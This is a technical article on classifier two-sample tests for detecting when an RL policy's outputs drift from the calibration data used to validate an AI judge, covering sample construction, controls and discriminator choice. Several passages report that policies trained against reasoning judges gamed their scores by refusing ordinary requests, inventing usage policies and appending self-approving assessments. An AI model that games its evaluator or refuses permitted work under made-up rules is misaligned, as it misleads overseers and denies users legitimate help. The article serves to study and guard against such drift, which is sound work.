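# Classifier two-sample tests for detecting when policy outputs have moved away from an AI judge's calibration text

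## What the test compares and why a judge needs it

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) is a statistical test of whether two collections of data came from the same source. The analyst trains a classifier to tell the collections apart, then measures its accuracy on items held out of training. If the collections are the same size, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, and reliably higher accuracy indicates that the collections differ. When the test is used for an AI judge, language models wrote both collections. One is the calibration text, which people used earlier to check the judge, and the other is a fresh sample from the model the judge is now scoring.

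### The training loop

Developers use AI judges because human ratings are slow and expensive. The model in training, called the policy, answers prompts. The judge, a second model, scores each answer in place of a human rater, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some judges are reward models, which developers train on human preferences to output a single number. Others are general-purpose language models with written grading instructions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one term for both, and the two-sample test works the same way for either.

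Before relying on a judge, a careful developer collects some outputs, asks people to label them, and measures how often the judge agrees. Those outputs and their human labels are the calibration text, which stays fixed while the policy keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which developers fine-tune a model on example answers, have people compare pairs of its responses, train the reward model on those comparisons, and only then optimise the policy. Every human label therefore applies to the early model's responses, which the policy's later responses resemble less and less.

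Many developers add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out by default after seeing no gain from it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tracked the departure directly. It counts a next token (a word or piece of a word) as supported if the distribution learned from the preference data gives it any probability, and the share of unsupported responses rose during training.

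The purpose of calibration text is to validate the judge against people. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "calibration" in another sense, in which a model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 verdicts given with 80% confidence, 80 turn out right. A judge can do well by one standard and badly by the other. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) garbled the words of summaries at increasing rates and found that a reward model's accuracy fell. On the most heavily garbled summaries, its confidence had also fallen, so it matched accuracy better than on clean text, even though the verdicts were worse.

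### Why the measured agreement goes out of date

Suppose a developer takes 2,000 answers from an early checkpoint (a saved state of the policy), asks people to mark each one acceptable or unacceptable, and finds that the judge gives the same verdict on 87% of them. The sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. After more training, the judge is scoring a much later checkpoint, but the developer still quotes the 87% measured on the early one.

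That figure is an average over particular texts. Write a(t) for the probability that the judge and a human rater agree on a text t, P for the distribution of the early checkpoint's answers and Q for the later one's. The developer estimated

A(P) = Σ P(t) a(t)

and would now like to know

A(Q) = Σ Q(t) a(t).

Suppose the judge agrees with people on 90% of short answers and 60% of long ones. The early checkpoint wrote long answers 10% of the time, so overall agreement was 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87. If the later checkpoint writes long answers 70% of the time, agreement falls to 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.69, even though the judge and the raters have not changed. The margin of 1.5 points does not account for this drop, because it covers only the random variation in which 2,000 answers were drawn from the same checkpoint.

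Agreement can also rise because the policy improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, with different shares of good answers in the calibration and test sets. At those rates, agreement is 75% when a quarter of the answers are good and 85% when three quarters are.

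Length is an easy case because the calibration text contains 200 long answers from which to re-estimate. Liu, Yu and colleagues encountered a harder case. They fine-tuned judges of several sizes and measured each judge's agreement with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on 738 fixed examples. After fine-tuning, judges that reason before scoring and judges that do not had fairly similar agreement, but they had very different effects in policy training. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges earned increasingly high scores from their own judge but, after a while, lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against reasoning judges also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by refusing the request as a breach of usage policy, inventing a policy to fit, and appending an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. One such policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter model,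 won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular benchmark scored by another AI judge. An early checkpoint is unlikely to have produced such answers for people to label. The experiment shows judges diverging from a stronger model, not from a panel of people, so applying the result to human raters is an inference, though a modest one.

New text does not always make a judge less reliable. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) calibrated a judging procedure on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from a different group, over 1,000 random splits. Its guarantee of human agreement still held more than 90% of the time, though the procedure could decide a slightly smaller share of cases. However, those chatbots differed from one another in ordinary ways, and the experiment did not include a policy being trained to raise that judge's score, which is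 the situation that worries developers most.

### Two-sample tests in general

A two-sample test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the calibration text and the policy sample come from the same distribution, P = Q. The analyst computes a single number from the two samples, the test statistic, and then finds the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a significance level chosen beforehand, often 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. Rejecting it when it is true is a false alarm, and the significance level caps how often that happens. Power is the probability of rejecting it when the distributions differ, so if power is low, a failure to reject is only weak evidence that the distributions are the same.

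Total variation distance measures how far apart P and Q are, which the p-value does not. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of texts, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the running example, long answers have probability 0.1 under P and 0.7 under Q, so the distance is at least 0.6. With equal numbers of answers from each checkpoint, no classifier can have expected accuracy above one half plus half the distance. A rule that assigns long answers to the later checkpoint and all others to the early one is right on 70% of the later answers and 90% of the early ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which is one half plus half of 0.6.

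The total variation distance also limits the harm. Since a(t) lies between 0 and 1, agreement cannot change by more than this distance as long as the judge and the raters treat each text as before. This limit is hard to use as reassurance because a classifier that separates the samples only puts a lower bound on the distance. If it fails to separate them, the distance could still be large, because the classifier may just be weak.

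### The five steps

Classical two-sample tests such as the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test work well on single measurements, but a text isn't one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a classifier that learns which features distinguish the two samples. In the example, with 2,000 new answers from the later checkpoint, their procedure runs as follows.

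1. Pool the samples and label each text by source: 0 for calibration text, 1 for policy sample. That makes 4,000 labelled texts. The labels record only where a text came from, and the human verdicts play no role.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a test part with no text in common, say 2,000 each.
3. Train a binary classifier, the discriminator, on the training part. For any text it outputs an estimated probability that the text came from the policy sample.
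4. Run the discriminator on the test part, count a probability above one half as a guess of "policy sample", and record the share of correct guesses. This held-out accuracy is the test statistic.
5. Compute the p-value from the accuracies that would occur if the sources were the same, when every guess amounts to a coin toss, and reject the null hypothesis if it is small enough.

A discriminator that learned only the length rule would classify about 1,600 of the 2,000 test texts correctly, compared with about 1,000 by chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab say the method's advantages include how easy this number is to interpret and the ability to inspect individual predictions to see where the samples differ. In one of their experiments, with between 138 and 394 test items, a small neural network separated research papers from different subject categories with a power of 1.00 on all five pairs. It raised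 false alarms 0.2% of the time when both samples came from the same category. Two checkpoints of one policy may differ much less than neuroscience papers and deep learning papers, which differ in vocabulary.

Friedman presented the idea in 2003, before it was called a classifier two-sample test, in *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing*. He too pooled the samples and trained a classifier on the source labels. He then used an ordinary one-dimensional test to compare the classifier's scores for the two samples, rather than counting correct guesses. Ramdas (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, later studied how much power a test loses by using accuracy. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same known spread and a linear classifier, the loss was at most a small constant factor.

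Friedman also warned that null hypotheses are seldom exactly true and that such tests "will nearly always reject given enough data". This is especially relevant to judges because even one training step slightly changes a policy's output distribution, so P = Q is false almost by construction. From a rejection alone, a developer learns only that the sample was large enough to detect a difference. It is more useful to know how far the classifier's accuracy is above one half, and on what kind of text.

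### What can change, and what the test can detect

A full record of one judgment has a prompt x, a response y, the judge's score s and a human label h. Its probability splits into three factors:

p(x) × π(y | x) × r(s, h | x, y).

The factor p is the mix of prompts, π is the policy, and r describes how the judge and the raters respond to a given text. Each can change without the others.

The prompts can change even when the policy does not, for example when a developer adds mathematics questions halfway through training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training often became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's own data. The developers therefore drew their prompts from the reward model's preference dataset and left out mathematics and competitive programming.

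Reinforcement learning is meant to change a policy's responses to the same prompts, and there is some evidence that a shift in responses reduces a judge's accuracy more than a shift in prompts. LeVine and colleagues translated English prompts, English summaries or both into other languages and measured how often a reward model picked the summary that people preferred. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both. The ordering is only suggestive, because translation is a crude stand-in for training and the reward model was small even for 2023.

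The relation between score and human label can change while every text stays the same. The judge model's provider may update it without notice, or the raters may get new instructions. The discriminator receives only prompts and responses, so it can detect changes in p and π but not in r. The test would therefore miss an update to the judge if the policy stayed the same.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes detecting changes in the judge itself with an anchor set, a fixed group of items with frozen human labels that the current judge scores again at regular intervals. If the scores change, the judge has changed, because the items and labels are fixed. Anchors cannot detect a change in the policy, which is what the two-sample test is for, so a developer who wants to detect both kinds of change needs both methods. Neither method measures how well the judge agrees with humans on the new outputs. That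 requires new human labels, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses to check a judge's fit again for each policy.

### Evidence for this use of the test

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that trains a discriminator to distinguish a judge's calibration text from current policy outputs and uses its held-out accuracy to test whether the two differ. The argument for doing so comes from related work.

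The closest method is DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025). After each round of policy training, DIAL samples responses from the updated policy and trains a critic, a small network on top of the reward model, to score the original preference data and the new responses as differently as possible. This is nearly the comparison a developer would want. DIAL then adjusts the reward model's internal representation until the critic can no longer tell the two sources apart. On a set of potentially harmful questions where the policy should either comply or refuse, policies trained this way improved faster than with a fixed reward model, over three random seeds. So a network can learn something useful to the judge from these two sources, but the experiment did not measure false alarms or power.

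Other researchers use statistical tests on language-model outputs for purposes other than protecting a judge. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model. One language model proposes a difference in words, and a second scores held-out responses without being shown which version wrote them. A rank test on the scores is then used to decide whether the difference is real, much as in Friedman's original scheme. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether a provider has swapped the model behind a service, and *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) treats the effect of an edited prompt as a difference between two output distributions. The fullest trial of the classifier two-sample test for detecting shift is in *Failing Loudly* by Rabanser,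 Günnemann and Lipton (2018), which used images. They found that comparing the outputs of an already trained image classifier detected shift better overall, but that the two-sample classifier was more helpful for describing a shift and judging whether it did harm.

Other work flags individual texts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested detecting inputs unlike the reward model's training data and passing them to a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) gives a reward model a second output that labels each input as familiar or not. If a policy starts giving one familiar kind of answer seven times as often, as in the running example, a comparison of whole samples can detect the change, but a detector that checks texts one at a time can miss it because each answer still looks familiar.

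## Building the two samples

A discriminator uses any regular difference between the two samples, whatever its cause. If the samples passed through different software or answer questions on different subjects, held-out accuracy can be high even though the policy has not changed. What high accuracy means therefore depends on how the developer collected the texts.

### The unit of comparison

Each item should contain only what the judge receives. If the judge scores one answer at a time, an item is a prompt and its response. If the judge picks the better of two answers, an item is a prompt and both responses, in the order the judge reads them. If the policy writes out its reasoning before answering and the training code strips that reasoning before scoring, the developer should also strip it from both samples, because text the judge never receives cannot affect its judgments.

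Leaving prompts out of the samples can hide a change. Suppose the early checkpoint refuses one request in ten, always a harmful one, and the later checkpoint also refuses one in ten but often refuses harmless ones. Refusals read much alike, so a discriminator trained only on responses may not detect the change, while one trained on prompts and responses together can learn that refusals now often follow harmless requests. In general, the total variation distance between two distributions of prompt-response pairs is at least as large as the distance between their response distributions.

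To measure drift when the judge compares two answers, the developer should also build the new pairs the same way as the calibration pairs, including the rule that decides which answer comes first. Suppose each calibration pair contains two answers from the early checkpoint, while the training loop compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer. A discriminator could then separate the samples easily even if the policy had not changed. This mismatch may well matter for the judge, but it isn't drift, because it existed on the first day of training.

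### Matched prompts

If the calibration text answers cooking questions and the policy sample answers legal ones, the discriminator can tell the samples apart by topic alone. The simplest remedy is for the developer to have the current policy answer the same prompts that were used for the calibration text. Every prompt then appears equally often in both samples, so the topic of a question no longer indicates which sample an answer came from.

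A classifier can still tell models apart under this design. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each, keeping 1,000 more for testing. The classifier identified which of five chat models had written a response 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Models of different sizes from the same family were harder to tell apart, with pairwise accuracy between 63.1% and 85.5%. Two checkpoints from one training run may be even harder to distinguish.

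Matched prompts can show whether the policy now answers the calibration prompts differently, but not whether the training prompts have changed. A developer who has added mathematics questions since calibration can test for that change separately by training a discriminator on prompts alone. The calibration prompts should also stay out of the policy's training data, because a policy may answer prompts it was trained on differently from new ones.

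### When the prompts cannot match

Sometimes a developer cannot rerun the old prompts. Privacy rules may have required deleting them, leaving only summaries or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). In long conversations, the user's later messages depend on the policy's earlier replies, so the prompts differ between runs after the first turn. In either case, the developer can use a conditional two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that the two policies respond alike to any given prompt, even if the mix of prompts differs.

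One version of the test gives each calibration item a weight,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x),

which is how many times likelier its prompt x is in the new mix than in the calibration mix. This is the density ratio of the prompts. Suppose mathematics made up 10% of the calibration prompts and makes up 40% of the new ones, and the rest are writing tasks. Mathematics items get weight 0.4/0.1 = 4 and writing items get 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. A discriminator that assigns all mathematics to the policy sample and all writing to the calibration text is right on 40% of the new items and 90% of the old ones. Its ordinary accuracy is 65%, even if the policy has not changed at all. With the weights, its score on the calibration text falls to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the average of 0.4 and 0.6 is exactly one half.

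Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, show that this holds for any classifier when the null hypothesis is true and the weights are correct. They use the same weights when training the classifier. The method assumes that every kind of prompt in one mix has some chance of appearing in the other, and that no weights are so extreme that a few items dominate the result. The developer must also estimate the weights accurately, on data not used for the test. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues used 80% of the data they had reserved for inference to estimate the ratio.

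In their simulations, the classifier-based test missed most real differences when the assumption of a bounded ratio failed. With ten background variables and a sample size of 2,000, it detected a shift in 99.0% of runs when the ratio was bounded, but a shift of the same size in only 8.8% when the ratio was unbounded. Even with a bounded ratio, the test raised too many false alarms in small samples. At a nominal rate of 5%, the actual rate was 21.6% at a sample size of 200 and 6.4% at 2,000. On a real dataset with 81 variables, the false alarm rate was above nominal with a simple linear estimate of the ratio and considerably lower with a more flexible one. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, so estimating the ratio for prompts is unlikely to be easier.

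A theorem in the same paper shows why some assumptions are unavoidable. If the conditioning variable is continuous and the test must control false alarms for every possible pair of distributions, its power cannot exceed its false-alarm rate. Each value of the variable occurs only once, so without assumptions any difference in the responses could be due to the prompts. The theorem does not strictly apply to text, which is discrete, but the practical difficulty is much the same if almost no prompt appears in both samples.

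The developer must also choose which mix of prompts to reproduce. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, argue for comparing the samples only under the conditions that the new data cover. In their example, a camera system has historical images from both day and night. A night batch containing only wolves and owls should not raise an alarm, but a daytime batch containing owls should. For a judge, the developer would weight the calibration text to resemble the current prompts, as in the mathematics example. If the current prompts include a subject that the calibration text never covered, weighting cannot help, and the developer should report that subject as uncovered.

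Cobb and Van Looveren also warn against getting a p-value the usual way, by shuffling the source labels many times and recomputing the statistic. Plain shuffling destroys the link between source and prompt, so a change in prompts alone can look significant. They instead reassign each label at random, using the estimated probability that an item with that prompt came from the new sample. These corrections add estimates that can be wrong, and matched prompts avoid them because every weight is 1 by design.

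### Artefacts of collection

Two samples can contain responses to the same prompts and still differ because of how the developer stored, cut or filtered them. Research on membership inference attacks, which are meant to determine whether a particular text was in a language model's training data, shows this risk most clearly. To evaluate an attack, researchers need texts from the training data, called members, and comparable texts from outside it.

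Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published datasets of this kind. They built "blind" methods, mostly simple classifiers, that never used the model and so had no information about its training. These beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets. One dataset took its members from Wikipedia pages dated before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, caught 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best attack caught 43.2% at the same false positive rate.

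Some of the differences were tiny. One dataset of Project Gutenberg books included only members and non-members published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had at some point changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Das and colleagues used such details to identify 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack. The builders of an image caption dataset had trained a classifier to select captions that were hard to tell apart, but the non-members had gone through a translation program that could not produce a non-breaking space.

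Later work confirmed the problem. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, reports that a bag-of-words classifier could tell members from non-members in every released dataset whose builders had collected the two groups after the fact. *FiMMIA* (2025) still found severe shifts in most of the newer text and image benchmarks it tested. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members on wording and length, and on quality and date where they could, then checked the result with a blind classifier. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member, was between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain (0.5 is chance). In a deliberately mismatched version of the benchmark, the attacks' AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

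A developer checking a judge should match the two samples on prompts and collection process but let the responses differ. Reinforcement learning changes wording and length, among other things, so choosing calibration texts that resemble the new outputs in those respects would hide the shift.

Judge data is likely to contain several artefacts. Chat models mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens, and one archive may have kept those markers while another dropped them. An annotation tool may have trimmed blank lines or converted curly quotation marks to straight ones. The early run may have capped answers at 512 tokens and the later run at 2,048, so that only the early sample has answers that stop mid-sentence. A classifier can identify the source from very little text. Sun and colleagues found that, given only the first token of a response, their classifier picked the right model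 from four or five candidates about half the time. The safest course is to store the raw output of both runs and convert it to the judge's input with the same code.

Decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, are harder to detect. Sun and colleagues sampled responses from one 8-billion-parameter model in four common ways and trained classifiers to tell the methods apart. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, depending on the pair. That is low, but with 2,000 test texts, accuracy under the null hypothesis is rarely more than about two points from 50%. A change from random sampling to always picking the most likely token could therefore cause a rejection even if the model hasn't changed.

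Some of these differences also affect the judge's inputs during training. If the policy now generates up to 2,048 tokens and the judge scores all of them, the judge's inputs have changed, although the policy may not have. The developer should then run the comparison twice, once with the current settings to check whether the judge is scoring unfamiliar text, and once with the old settings to check whether the policy is responsible.

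Selection is harder to undo. Suppose 20% of the early checkpoint's answers were borderline, annotators disagreed on half of those, and the developer kept only answers on which they agreed. About 11% of the calibration text (10 answers in every 90) would then be borderline, compared with 20% of a fresh sample from the same checkpoint. A discriminator that recognises borderline answers could reach about 54% accuracy from this difference alone, enough to reject the null hypothesis with 2,000 test texts. Das and colleagues recommend applying the same filter to both sides. This works for rules about the text itself, such as a minimum length, but not for annotator agreement, because nobody has labelled the new answers. If the full batch from before annotation still exists, the developer can run the test on that instead. The 87% agreement in the running example would still be weak evidence about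 borderline answers.

Removing duplicates from only one sample can have a similar effect. A developer might deduplicate the calibration text to avoid paying for the same label twice, but leave the policy sample as it is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that deduplicating the two sides differently changes their distributions, and cite an AUC of up to 0.86 for a bag-of-words classifier on data prepared this way.

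### Splitting by prompt

The developer should split the pool into training and test parts by prompt, so that all responses to one prompt go to the same part.

Suppose the calibration text has four answers to each of 500 prompts, and the policy sample has four answers to each of 500 other prompts from the same pool. Suppose also that the policy has not changed, so a sound test should find no difference. If the developer splits the 4,000 answers at random into equal training and test halves, about seven in eight test answers will have at least one other answer to the same prompt in the training half. A discriminator that memorised which source went with which topic would classify all of those correctly and half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 94%. Splitting by prompt removes this advantage, because the topics memorised in training need not appear in the test half.

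With matched prompts, randomly splitting the responses biases accuracy in the opposite direction. Suppose each prompt has one answer from each source. If the calibration answer to a question about sourdough is in the training part, the memorising discriminator will wrongly assign the policy's answer about sourdough to the calibration text. This happens for about half of the test answers, and the discriminator guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is near 25%. In practice, discriminators memorise less perfectly, but the bias could still hide a real shift.

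Das and colleagues found evidence of this leak in excerpts from books. The AUC of their blind classifier fell from 91.4% to 80.3% when they kept each author entirely in either training or testing. Much of the remaining signal probably came from real differences between the two sets, since every non-member was first published in 2023 or later. Splitting by prompt likewise cannot correct for prompts that come from different pools, because a discriminator can learn to assign any mathematical text to the policy sample.

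Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed that clusters of related text can make samples from the same source distinguishable. They shuffled a single blogger's posts, divided them into separate sets and cut each post into sequences. A small classifier separated two of the sets with an AUC of 52.0% at five sequences per post and 58.6% at twenty-five. A test for whether a model had trained on one set gave a false positive in every configuration they tried. Each post had its own topic, so taking more sequences from each one made the sets easier to tell apart.

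Prompts that paraphrase each other, share a template or ask about the same document should stay on the same side of the train-test split, as should all the turns of one conversation. Drawing several answers per prompt also makes the test texts less independent, and the p-value calculation has to account for this.

### Control comparisons

Even a careful developer may miss an artefact, so they should first run the whole procedure on cases with a known answer. The basic negative control compares two samples drawn from one checkpoint with the same prompts and settings but different random seeds. The classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%. A single control can still give a false alarm, so running several is more informative.

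Wang and colleagues used a control of this kind for membership inference. Developers of some open models publish the shuffled order of the training data. Texts from before and after a checkpoint therefore come from the same distribution, although the checkpoint was trained only on the earlier ones. They trained blind classifiers on 4,000 texts from each side and tested them on 1,000 from each. The best AUC for each way of representing the text was between 0.490 and 0.505, with a standard error of about 0.013.

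The control should use the same discriminator as the real test, because a weak discriminator can let the control pass by missing an artefact that a stronger one would find. When Zhao and colleagues compared original texts with paraphrases by GPT-4, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 76.2% and a small neural network had 99.0%.

A second negative control trains the discriminator on prompts alone. If it beats chance in a design meant to match the prompts, the prompts do not match. Zhao and colleagues used related reasoning on a different problem. They trained one classifier on text and another on text plus the signals they cared about, and counted only the second classifier's advantage over the first. Where the prompts cannot be matched, a developer could similarly compare a prompt-only discriminator with one trained on both prompts and responses, as a rough check on the weighted test.

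The positive control adds a known change to one sample. Wang and colleagues give the example of attaching a fixed phrase to the start of every text on one side, which would allow almost perfect separation. Detecting such an obvious change only confirms that the code runs. A more useful control alters a fraction f of one sample, in a way that never occurs in the other. The total variation distance is then f, so changing one answer in five caps expected accuracy at 60%. The developer can lower f to find the smallest change that this discriminator detects at this sample size. The change should resemble something the developer fears, such as the self-approving assessments that policies learned to append in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

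### A specification for the running example

If each of the 2,000 labelled answers in the running example responds to a different prompt, and the developer saved the early checkpoint, a full specification could be as follows.

1. An item is a prompt with its response, exactly as the judge receives them.
2. The later checkpoint answers the same 2,000 prompts once each. The early checkpoint answers them twice more, with new random seeds. All three runs use the original template, decoding settings and length limit.
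3. One script converts every raw output, old and new, into the judge's input format. If a filter removes an answer from either sample in a comparison, the other sample loses its answer to that prompt too.
4. The developer groups related prompts, then assigns about 1,000 prompts to training and 1,000 to testing. Each comparison has about 2,000 texts in each part.
5. The same discriminator, trained afresh each time, makes the comparisons below.

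| Comparison | Expected accuracy | Reading of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Two new samples from the early checkpoint | About 50% | Consistently higher accuracy points to a fault in the code or the split |
| Calibration text and a new early sample | About 50% | Higher accuracy points to an artefact of storage, settings or selection |
| Two new early samples, one with a self-assessment added to a fifth of its answers | At most about 60% | Accuracy near 50% means the discriminator is too weak to find this change |
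| New early sample and later sample | About 80% if it learns only the length rule | Accuracy above chance points to a change in the policy |
| Calibration text and later sample | About 80% if it learns only the length rule | This is the main test, and both artefacts and policy changes affect it |

The extra runs produce 4,000 more answers than the main test needs but require no human labels. If the early checkpoint no longer exists, the developer can instead use two samples from the later one in the first and third comparisons, but loses the direct check for artefacts in the calibration text.

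The pattern across the comparisons is more useful than a correction made by subtracting one accuracy from another, because each accuracy only puts a lower bound on a distance. Suppose classifiers distinguish the calibration text from both the later sample and a new early sample with 58% accuracy, but distinguish the two new samples from each other with only 50% accuracy, which is chance. Most likely, something changed the calibration text after the early checkpoint generated it, so the developer should check the annotation tool and the filters before concluding that the policy has changed.

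## Choosing the discriminator

The discriminator limits which differences the test can detect. If the later checkpoint uses the same words as the early one in a different order, a discriminator that only counts words will stay near 50% accuracy however many texts the developer collects. Reducing texts to features can shrink the total variation distance between the two sources but never increase it, which favours using the whole text. But a discriminator with more to learn needs more training texts, and the developer cannot also use those texts for testing.

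### The candidates

The numbers of training texts in this table are rules of thumb, not published results.

| Discriminator | Information it uses | Training texts per source | Cost | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts | Length, headings, lists, bold text | A hundred or more | Seconds | High: one weight per count |
| Linear model or boosted trees on n-grams | Words and short phrases | Several hundred or more | Seconds to minutes | High for a linear model, which ranks phrases |
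| Simple classifier on frozen embeddings | A general summary of content and style | A few hundred | One encoder run per text | Low |
| Simple classifier on the judge's hidden states | The judge's internal summary of the text | A few hundred | One judge run per text | Low |
| Small transformer trained from scratch | Words and their order | Several thousand | Minutes on a graphics processor | Low |
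| Fine-tuned encoder or language model | Words, order and meaning | A thousand or more | Minutes to hours on a graphics processor | Low |

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With ten counts as features, it learns only eleven numbers. In the running example, length alone separates the checkpoints with 80% accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that formatting marks alone identified which of five chat models had written a response 73.1% of the time. But counts leave out a lot of information. When the same researchers told four open models to answer in plain text, a classifier that used the whole response picked the right model 91.4% of the time, compared with 96.3% without the instruction.

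Sun and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. They used single words and word pairs, giving more weight to those frequent in one response but rare elsewhere. The regression was 85.5% accurate at identifying which of the five chat models wrote a response, while a fine-tuned neural classifier reached 95.1% on responses without punctuation or formatting. The simpler model's advantage is that its largest weights give the developer a list of phrases to check.

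McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, trained boosted trees to tell human text from machine text using n-grams of words, characters and parts of speech. Boosted trees are many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. On one dataset, the trees had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 98.7, against 96.9 for the best published neural detector. On two others, the neural detectors scored about two and three points higher than the trees.

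A pretrained encoder is a neural network that converts a text into an embedding. The developer can keep the encoder's weights fixed ("frozen") and train only a simple classifier on its embeddings. McGovern and colleagues did this with BERT, an early encoder, and logistic regression to distinguish human text from machine text. The F1 score was 0.998, against 0.992 for the trees on n-grams. After a paraphrasing program rewrote the texts, the scores were 0.811 and 0.761, respectively. Human and machine text probably differ more than two checkpoints do, so a developer comparing checkpoints should expect lower scores.

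The judge is usually a neural network too, so a discriminator with access to its weights can use its hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way to a score, instead of an encoder's embeddings. Earlier evidence supports this approach: the best shift detector in Rabanser and colleagues' trials and the DIAL critic both worked from what an already trained model computes. Hidden states also restrict the comparison to information that can affect the score. But a policy may exploit the very differences that the judge fails to represent. If a sincere refusal and a refusal based on a made-up rule produce nearly the same hidden states, this discriminator will miss a change from one to the other. Hidden states are therefore useful alongside a general encoder, but should not replace it.

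Fine-tuning adapts the encoder itself to the task. Sun and colleagues obtained their main results by fine-tuning LLM2vec, an encoder built from a large language model, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also fine-tuned four older models. The table gives the percentage of responses that each classifier assigned to the right source. "Instruct" models have been trained to follow instructions, unlike "base" models.

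| Models to tell apart | Chance | LLM2vec | GPT-2 | BERT | ELMo | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 20 | 97.1 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| Four instruct models | 25 | 96.3 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| Four base models | 25 | 87.3 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 67.9 |

On the chat models, the four older encoders scored within two points of one another. On the base models, which were harder to tell apart, the best encoder beat the worst by 21 points. Two checkpoints of one policy are also likely to be hard to tell apart, so the choice of encoder may matter more for them than it did for the chat models.

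A smaller encoder can still do well with few texts. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa (125 or 355 million parameters, depending on the version) to recognise machine-written text. On a benchmark with only 1,000 training texts, the larger version had an AUC of 0.976. But a discriminator can fail when it is reused on different text. At a false positive rate of 1%, one detector caught 80.1% of machine-written texts on the benchmark that supplied its training data, but only 3.8% on another. A developer should therefore train a new discriminator for each comparison and avoid ready-made detectors of AI text.

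A transformer trained from scratch uses word order without relying on a pretrained model. Zhao and colleagues built theirs from two blocks of the GPT-2 architecture, few enough to limit overfitting, and it separated originals from paraphrases much better than a bag-of-words classifier did. They avoided pretraining because the pretraining data might have influenced the comparison. That risk matters less for a judge, since a model generated both samples. The small transformer has to learn everything about language from the samples, so a pretrained encoder is usually better. An exception is when the classifier needs to find artefacts in characters that the encoder's text processing discards, such as unusual spaces or, in some encoders, capital letters.

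If the developer has the weights of both checkpoints, there is also a discriminator that needs no training. For each prompt x and response y, the developer computes the probability that each checkpoint would produce y, and guesses the later checkpoint if

π_later(y | x) > π_early(y | x).

With matched prompts and equal sample sizes, this rule has the highest possible expected accuracy, which is one half plus half the total variation distance. The probabilities must include the effects of the decoding settings. If the policy reasons before answering, the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, which is impractical to compute. The rule also doesn't account for how the developer filtered or stored the calibration text. A trained discriminator is still necessary if the early weights are gone or if differences from filtering or storage matter.

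### How different two checkpoints are likely to be

Sun and colleagues tested how accurately outputs from models of varying similarity could be told apart. Accuracy was 97.2% to 99.9% for pairs of chat models from different companies, lower for different sizes within one family, and lowest, at no more than 60%, for different decoding methods of one model.

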